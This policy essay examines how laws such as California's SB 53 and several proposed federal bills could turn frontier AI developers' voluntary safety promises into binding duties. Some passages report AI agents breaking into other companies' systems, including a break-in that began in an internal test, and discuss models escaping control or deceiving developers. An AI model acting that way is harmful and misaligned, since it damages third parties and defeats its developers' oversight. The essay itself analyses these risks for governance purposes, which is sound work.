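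SB 53's clearest addition is that companies must now give the state information about incidents and internal use. Outsiders can't see these reports, because the law keeps them out of California's public records. The state is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027.

That summary may leave out the kind of incident that alarmed people in 2026. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into other companies' systems injured nobody, so a developer would have to report such a case only if it met another part of the definition, for instance if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in the summer are therefore weak evidence that SB 53 makes companies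 report incidents.

In the first well-known accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own framework. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that it intended this requirement only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

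A campaign group's accusation doesn't establish a breach. Before 2026 such a dispute would have been about a company's reputation, but now an Attorney General can take it to court. The case also shows a weakness in making companies follow rules they wrote themselves, because OpenAI could defend itself by explaining what it had meant by its rules.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent it. At most, SB 53 requires a developer that weakens its published framework to justify the change in public. A company may be able to avoid even that by limiting its legally enforceable framework to its safest promises and putting bolder ones in a separate voluntary document.

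### How can ordinary law enforce a promise?

Some promises have legal force even without a statute on AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company made the claim voluntarily.

The Commission used this power against Facebook in 2011, charging it with misleading users about who could see their information. Facebook settled by accepting an order about its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. Similarly, a frontier developer could face charges if it told customers that it tested every model for whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and then skipped the tests.

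This remedy fits catastrophic risk poorly. A promise about how a company trains its models, or uses them internally, may not matter to anyone deciding whether to buy a subscription. A company can also stay honest by promising less, for example by saying in its framework that it may change its safeguards when circumstances change. SB 53 solves part of this problem by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not they mislead a customer.

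Under negligence law, a company can be liable even if it promised nothing. Someone can sue if the company's failure to take reasonable care harmed them. Wildeford explains that courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do. If most frontier developers test their models in a certain way before release, a developer that doesn't will find its conduct harder to defend. Voluntary commitments can therefore raise the standard of care for companies that never made them.

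*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, which Wildeford cites, applies existing law to three possible AI disasters. In the first, a careless developer's system creates a computer worm that spreads widely. In the second, a system pursues its goals in a harmful way. In the third, a developer fails to take reasonable precautions against malicious users.

A whole industry can also be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm. An American appeals court held the tugs' owners liable, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the opinion, later proposed a formula for such cases. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Under this formula, a company would be negligent if it skipped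 a $50 million test that would have removed a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, because the expected loss was $100 million.

The formula gives a clear answer for a catastrophe, but a court may be unable to enforce it. The loss could exceed everything the company owns, or leave nobody able to sue. Victims may also struggle to prove what a developer should have foreseen about a system that no one fully understands.

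Some members of Congress want to make lawsuits over smaller harms easier to win. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and one from Representative Lori Trahan, that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. These lawsuits could make developers more careful about minor break-ins that resemble the start of a major one.

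### How did company policies become legal duties?

Wildeford describes a common path by which voluntary practice becomes law. First, a few companies write internal policies. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, and companies work out how to meet them. The methods that work become normal practice in the industry. If some companies don't follow that practice, or if it isn't good enough, legislators turn it into binding rules and may add requirements of their own.

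Frontier AI has followed this path quickly. SB 53 took effect 27 months after Anthropic published the first safety framework, whereas aviation had decades to develop its standards, according to Wildeford.

The companies that voluntarily adopted safety frameworks early made the law easier to write. They showed that a company could produce a framework and still compete, and their documents gave legislators something to copy. A law written this way has more effect on companies that lag behind than on the leaders, whose existing practices it is based on.

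SB 53 made developers' voluntary promise to have a framework binding, but not their promise to stop when safeguards fall short. If a developer's framework includes a commitment to stop, the law requires the developer to follow it, but the developer can remove it from the framework. The promise that mattered most for catastrophic risk therefore remained the easiest to withdraw. Illinois's audits are an example of the added requirements Wildeford describes, because outsiders could confirm only about half of what companies had promised the White House, as Wang and colleagues found in 2025.

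### What would the federal bills add?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power.

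| Bill | Who checks the models | When officials can stop one | Internal deployment | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Before release, or in an emergency | Evaluators test the model first | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before release, by refusing approval | Approval is for release | Survive |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | In an emergency | Frameworks and emergency orders cover it | Survive in the November rewrite, but not in the July version |
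| AI Kill Switch Act | No routine checks | After a serious incident | Applies only to systems offered to outsiders | Its sponsor opposes a federal ceiling |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a developer can't release an advanced model without approval, so the model stays off the market until the regulator decides. Under an emergency power, the developer can go ahead unless officials stop it in time. Requiring approval is safer if officials often miss dangers, but it also delays harmless models. Schiff had argued in October that the profit motive and a worldwide collective action problem made self-policing inadequate, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

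#### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require two kinds of outside check that SB 53 does not. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

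The bill is meant to stop these organisations from being lenient. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The White House Accord gives auditors no comparable reason to be strict.

The test for adequate safeguards is less demanding than it sounds, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths. If officials value each life at $10 million, the expected cost is $10 billion, and the model would pass if it were expected to produce $20 billion in benefits. A rule with a fixed limit on acceptable risk could block the same model regardless of its benefits.

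The July text would also let the new regulator raise the computing and revenue thresholds, but not lower them. If researchers find ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall below 10^26 operations and outside the law, and the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

The bill would require a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. According to Crowell & Moring, the Commerce Secretary could suspend development or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 counts it only if someone dies or is injured.

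Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, began to rewrite it in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Hashim and colleagues still consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills, because it would set no binding federal safety standards.

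#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released an outline of this bill on 19 November and then a discussion draft. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

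The draft would also authorise the Commerce Department's testing centre for advanced AI to make companies adopt and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to model development, possibly including computing power. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let the centre ban AI research done entirely by AI.

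None of the other three bills described here deals with the pace of development so directly. That may matter because, in Gan's model, a common limit on speed reduced the risk much more than a rule on safety spending did. But regulators would need a way to measure capability growth that companies can't easily manipulate. A limit on computing power would be simpler to check, although better methods could let a company progress faster with the same amount.

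The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent might win a lawsuit without showing that the developer had been careless, which is often the hardest part of a negligence case. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would allow civil penalties and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would do so after 18 months.

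#### The AI Kill Switch Act

This bill, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the break-in began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt a completely new system until it had been on sale for some time, although regulators might treat a new version of an existing product as the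 same system.

#### Proposals on either side

Other proposals are more restrictive than these four. Crowell & Moring describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

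Anthropic's own draft of October 2026 would restrict the government more. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and only after persuading a federal judge in Washington. This procedure would replace sudden directives like the one Anthropic faced in June and protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the danger would continue while the judge took time to understand the evidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

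Amodei's outline of 30 November went further than his company's draft. According to Common Dreams, the outline would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before developing their models further.

### Should federal law override state law?

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. The federal law can set a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may exceed but not go below. Suppose Congress required companies to report incidents within seven days. If that were a floor, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour rule, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day rule. If it were a ceiling, companies would have seven days in both states.

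The July version of the FRONTIER Act leaned toward setting a ceiling on state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The November rewrite would set a floor instead, but someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective".

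Industry groups want one national rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that conflicting requirements could be especially costly for smaller businesses. His association estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions and that most of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

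Schruers's argument applies more strongly to state laws on chatbots or age checks than to laws on catastrophic risk. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on large companies that can afford to file reports in several states. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he called three years "a lifetime in AI" and objected to a proposal to override state laws for that long.

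Whether preemption increases catastrophic risk depends on what replaces the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, to be the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would have overridden so many state laws. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Its October draft would override some state laws, which is consistent with that position only if one considers the draft strong.

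In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has since tried to limit those laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the Commission has no authority to do this.

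Government pressure can stop a binding rule without a court ruling, just as it can restrain a company. Fiefia's own bill, which resembled SB 53, passed a Utah House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado rewrote its broader AI law in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

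### How likely is a federal law?

None of the four bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican author, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. By early December he had not signed on to Trahan's rewrite. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act to pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

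Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overcoming a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so at least four Republican senators would have to agree. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join all the Democrats.

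Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, so a veto is a serious possibility. But some Republicans have supported binding rules. Maloy co-wrote the SAFE AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Senate Republican leader John Thune has worked with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a draft about catastrophic AI risks.

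Requirements for disclosure and outside audits have the best chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already support them. Licensing and limits on the pace of development would do more to slow a dangerous race, but would also cost the companies more and give the Trump administration more power over them. If Trump signs a law in 2027, it will probably look more like SB 53 with an audit requirement than like the SAFE AI Act.

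## How can binding rules fail to reduce the risk?

Even if the SAFE AI Act became law as its sponsors drafted it, it might do little to reduce catastrophic risk. It could take effect too late, or put an agency in charge that can't judge the models. Developers could have weakened it while Congress was writing it, and officials could use its powers arbitrarily. The dangerous model could also come from a company the law doesn't cover.

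### Rules that start too late

Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after signing. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

AI could change a great deal in the 18 months between the bill becoming law and most of its rules applying. A common measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete in about half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months. If a model could manage an eight-hour task when the bill became law, its successors 18 months later could manage a task of about 180 hours, which is more than a month of full-time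 work.

| Wait | What would wait | Growth in task length if it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | The rules due under the AI Kill Switch Act | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 18 months | Most of the SAFE AI Act | 23 times | 6 times |
| 3 years | New state rules, under a House draft of June 2026 | 512 times | 35 times |

A safety standard written for today's models may not suit the models it eventually covers, because longer tasks give a model more chances to do something harmful between human checks. A developer that finished a frontier model every 90 days would also train six before the rules took effect. However, the three-year figures are an unreliable extrapolation, and a model that can work for a month is not 23 times as dangerous as one that can work for a day.

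Those 18 months come on top of the time Congress takes to pass the bill. Semafor described a Senate draft by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

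Some delay is justified because regulators need time to write standards and hire people who can apply them, and companies need time to comply. Don Beyer, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, said Congress must act swiftly and also "get it right", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. At the time, the sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the bill's text.

The best reply to the worry about delay is that a law's provisions can take effect at different times. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to issue its rules, Broadband Breakfast reports. Congress can also draft quickly when it wants to. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, though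 neither chamber had passed it by early December.

An emergency power is useful only if officials know when to use it. If the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators started work only when the slower measures took effect, the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model from the start but might have to rely on its developer to report the danger. Congress could reduce this problem by starting the reporting duties immediately, since large developers already have to send similar reports to California.

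### A testing centre with $10 million a year

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for advanced AI, would do much of the work under the SAFE AI Act. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by América TeVé. That is 0.02% of the revenue of a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

If CAISI spent its whole budget on placing evaluators inside the five leading American developers, it would have $2 million for each. Assuming a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for five people per company and leave nothing for computing power, standards or a head office.

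The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. It hired one in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as its acting director. Other staff have left too. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems operate.

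With a larger budget, a public body can test AI systems itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. In December 2025 the institute reported that developers' safeguards were improving, but that every system it had tested still had vulnerabilities. Anyone can use published findings like these to question a company's account of its safeguards. A regulator without them has little evidence to check that account against.

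Money alone wouldn't solve the problem, because testers don't yet have good methods for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests would check only whether the booking was right, so they would miss an enormous mistake the agent made along the way. There is no standard process yet for checking all the steps. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, said in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

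Political control could also weaken a testing agency. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that White House officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but extra money wouldn't help the centre reduce risk much if it couldn't publish unwelcome results.

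Congress could fix the shortage of money more easily than the shortage of methods. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a House draft from June would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre for three years. That is ten times its present budget, although Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money. Congress could also charge developers a fee. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay $50 million a year.

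The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. This would give the government access to expertise it lacks, but officials would still need to know enough to recognise a careless evaluator. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated work on the 737 MAX to Boeing and didn't notice what Boeing had left out. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one developer sees some benefit in a capable public tester.

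### Rules that developers help to write

Regulatory capture happens when the companies a rule is supposed to control shape it to serve their own interests. In AI, people use the term for two opposite complaints. Some accuse large developers of seeking strict rules that only they can afford to follow. Others fear that developers will get weak rules that let them carry on as before.

David Sacks made the first complaint about Anthropic. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has similarly warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

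Most of the proposals address this complaint by exempting small companies. The House draft from June covered only developers with gross revenue above $500 million, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover companies that have very large models and either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Neither would cover a start-up with a small model and a few customers.

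Thresholds don't protect a challenger that has just grown large enough for the rules to apply. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. This gives the leaders some advantage, though a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to comply.

The exemption can also exclude a dangerous company from the rules. A new developer might raise several billion dollars and train a very powerful model before selling anything, and a test based only on revenue would exempt that developer. Anthropic's spending test would cover it, so in this case the wider rule is better for safety.

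Regulatory capture is more serious for catastrophic risk when it produces weak rules. In a 2024 study of how AI companies influence policy, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The interviews help identify how companies influence policy, but they don't measure how often companies succeed.

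Anthropic's draft AI safety bill shows how hard it can be to tell public-spirited advice from self-interest. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* recounts that the company shared the draft privately with lawmakers and that the public learned of it through Politico. The bill would require independent evaluations, which could reduce risk. But it would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who wants the contract again next year could still be tempted to be lenient.

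Companies can influence a bill without writing all of it. According to Semafor, frontier developers and advocacy groups have both given Senate staff comments on draft text that the public hasn't seen. Staff need that technical advice because Congress has few experts of its own, but outsiders can't check who suggested which changes.

Developers and their investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. The publication Transformer expects AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed what donors spent in 2026.

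AI developers sometimes fund opposing sides in a debate over a law. Their spending can still do harm, because a legislator who depends on money from either side has a reason to listen to a developer before anyone else.

Other groups can campaign to protect or strengthen binding rules. In June ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Her November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force, although that doesn't prove the advertisements worked. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), more than a dozen organisations asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards.

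SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds. Government standards would address that weakness, but developers would still know more about their models than the people setting the standards. A poorly funded agency may have to rely on the developers' expertise, which makes regulatory capture more likely.

### Coercion without a settled rule

A government can also restrain developers without passing a law that specifies when it will do so. The Trump administration did this in June 2026, while calling its review of frontier models voluntary.

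The background was a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic said it had asked the department not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the department moved to label Anthropic a national-security supply-chain risk.

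In April Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it widely. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to set up voluntary reviews of up to 30 days for frontier models before public release.

A week later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies, and Fable 5, a version with safeguards for general use, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep both models from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching them off for every customer.

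On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the administration, then about 20. The administration had requested this, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Hours later Anthropic said the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Fable 5, which Anthropic had pitched as the safer model, remained unavailable until the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

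The arrangement continued in another form. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that CNBC's sources said in July that both companies needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their cybersecurity models. The White House still called participation voluntary.

Export controls are a real legal power, but no rule specified which abilities would trigger a restriction, what evidence officials would need, or what a company could do to get the restriction lifted. OpenAI received its request while its main rival's models were offline. A request that follows a punishment works much like an order, even if refusing it breaks no law. OpenAI complied, but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

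#### The administration's case

Officials had a real danger to consider, since Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos could find flaws that hackers might exploit. Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", and added that there was some truth in the warning.

The administration also acted quickly, restricting the two Anthropic models three days after their release, when Congress had no bill ready that could have done so. If a model really could help someone attack a power grid or a hospital, waiting for a statute would have been reckless. Discretion also lets officials deal with dangers that legislators have not foreseen, and secrecy may be necessary when the evidence would show attackers what to try.

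But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed there was a factual basis for the action against Fable. Officials may have known something he didn't. Since they gave little public explanation, outsiders couldn't tell whether the controls were a response to a danger or a continuation of the quarrel with the Pentagon.

#### The case against discretion

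The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that no specific statute or published criteria limit this power, and that the executive doesn't have to publish its reasons or offer an appeal. Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the administration's AI task force, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato calls this a possible case of jawboning, in which officials use informal threats to pressure companies. It warns that a president could use the same power against a company whose models he considered politically biased.

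Trahan made a similar complaint in fewer words: "No law. No process. No oversight."

Cato's claim that a company can't turn to the courts isn't true of all the government's actions against Anthropic. The company sued over the Pentagon's measures in March and won a temporary block within weeks. In August the judge permanently blocked one of the supply-chain designations because it violated the company's constitutional rights and the law on administrative procedure. In September an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different statute. But both final rulings took more than five months, and the export controls lasted 18 days, so a full lawsuit over them would have come too late to help.

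The June measures were poorly suited to reducing catastrophic risk. They limited who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from training new ones or using them internally, where a model could still escape control.

They may also have taught developers to be less open. Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic's warning for the extra scrutiny. If a company that reports a dangerous ability loses its products for two weeks while a quieter rival keeps selling, other developers have a reason to test less thoroughly or say less about what they find. A settled rule can encourage openness by punishing concealment and treating all companies with the same kind of model alike.

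A law could keep the speed and remove much of the arbitrariness. Anthropic's draft would make officials wait for a judge's approval, but Congress could let an order take effect immediately and lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. Officials would have to state their reasons to the judge, in private if necessary. They could still issue a mistaken order, but it would end sooner and the company would know how to challenge it.

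Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, because developers would need approval before release. Whether that would be an improvement depends more on whether officials had to apply the same published test to every developer than on how much power the Act gave them.

### Developers outside the law

An American law can't directly control a company that trains its models in China and has no American business. Open-weight models are also hard for it to control, because anyone can download them. If the best ones are about four months behind the frontier, a law that kept a dangerous American model off the market might delay public access to similar abilities by only about four months.

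Four months could still be valuable. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. A rule that gave every important company the same time would reduce the damage, though it could not stop the ability from spreading.

A power to shut down a model does very little once its weights are public, because the original developer can stop its own service but can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Rules for open-weight models therefore have to apply before publication, and to developers in more than one country, because a single foreign release can undo them.

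Amodei cites foreign competition as a reason against a full pause. In his November essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he also wanted progress to slow enough for people to manage it safely. Trump goes further. He treats the industry as critical to global competition and has resisted anything that could hinder it.

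How much a national rule's limited reach weakens it depends on how many dangerous developers it misses and how they react. Suppose six American developers and two foreign ones each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With no rule, the chance that none of them causes one is 43%. An American law that halved the risk from the six would raise that chance to 60%, and a rule that halved the risk from all eight would raise it to 66%. The American law would therefore provide about seven-tenths of the broader rule's benefit.

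The benefit would shrink if foreign developers took advantage of the law to race harder. The American law would do more harm than good in this example only if it pushed the risk at each foreign developer above about 23%. That could happen, but a defender of racing has to argue that the reaction would be that large, rather than just point to competition from China.

The limited reach of binding rules is also a poor reason to prefer voluntary commitments, because a company's promise binds only that company. A promise by Anthropic doesn't bind Chinese developers or xAI. Governments also have tools that companies lack, such as making market access conditional on safety. The EU AI Act already applies to models that foreign developers put on the European market, but a developer that gives its weights away and needs no European revenue has less to lose from being excluded from that market.

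The United States can also restrict the supply of advanced chips. This could slow foreign developers without their agreement, but only if they can't get the chips by other routes. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. The allegations increased bipartisan support for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. Crowell & Moring thought Congress might act on chip exports before the new members take their seats.

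#### What an international agreement would add

An agreement between the United States and China could cover developers that neither country can regulate alone. It would also weaken the argument that one side must hurry because the other will. If both accepted the same limit on training, neither would fall behind the other by following it. They could also agree to stop developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of danger, which is the clearest example of a protection that a national law can't provide.

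Each side of an agreement would need a way to catch the other cheating. Inspectors can count large data centres and advanced chips, but they can't easily see what a computer is training. A country could also make faster progress without adding chips by improving its training methods. A limited agreement, for example to report serious incidents or keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, would require less inspection but would leave most of the competition to develop AI unrestricted.

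After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. Washington called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country's developers may train.

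## When are developers' own choices the main lever?

No American statute or agreement between the United States and China limits what a company may train. A frontier developer's managers are usually the only people who can stop a training run it is considering. But their choices are the main lever only if better choices would reduce catastrophic risk more than any rule that could take effect in time. A careful developer may have little of its own risk left to remove, and most of the danger may come from another company.

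The case for relying on rules is weaker when the danger arises before a law takes effect, or when it comes from training and internal deployment that the rules don't cover. It is also weaker when officials lack knowledge that only the developer has, or when the law only requires developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves. Even then, voluntary action can make up for the rules' shortcomings only if the leading developer can slow down without losing its lead and its managers are willing to do so.

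### The lowest dike and the best vaccine

Economists had traditionally assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute to a shared good, as when neighbours pay into a fund. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described alternatives such as a weakest-link rule, where everyone gets only the smallest individual contribution, and a best-shot rule, where everyone gets the largest.

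Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with an imaginary low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on his own land. If four dikes are five metres high and the fifth is two, a three-metre flood gets in. Only raising the lowest dike makes the island safer. Vaccine research is closer to a best-shot rule. If five laboratories each develop a vaccine and everyone can have the most effective one, the other four matter only as a reserve.

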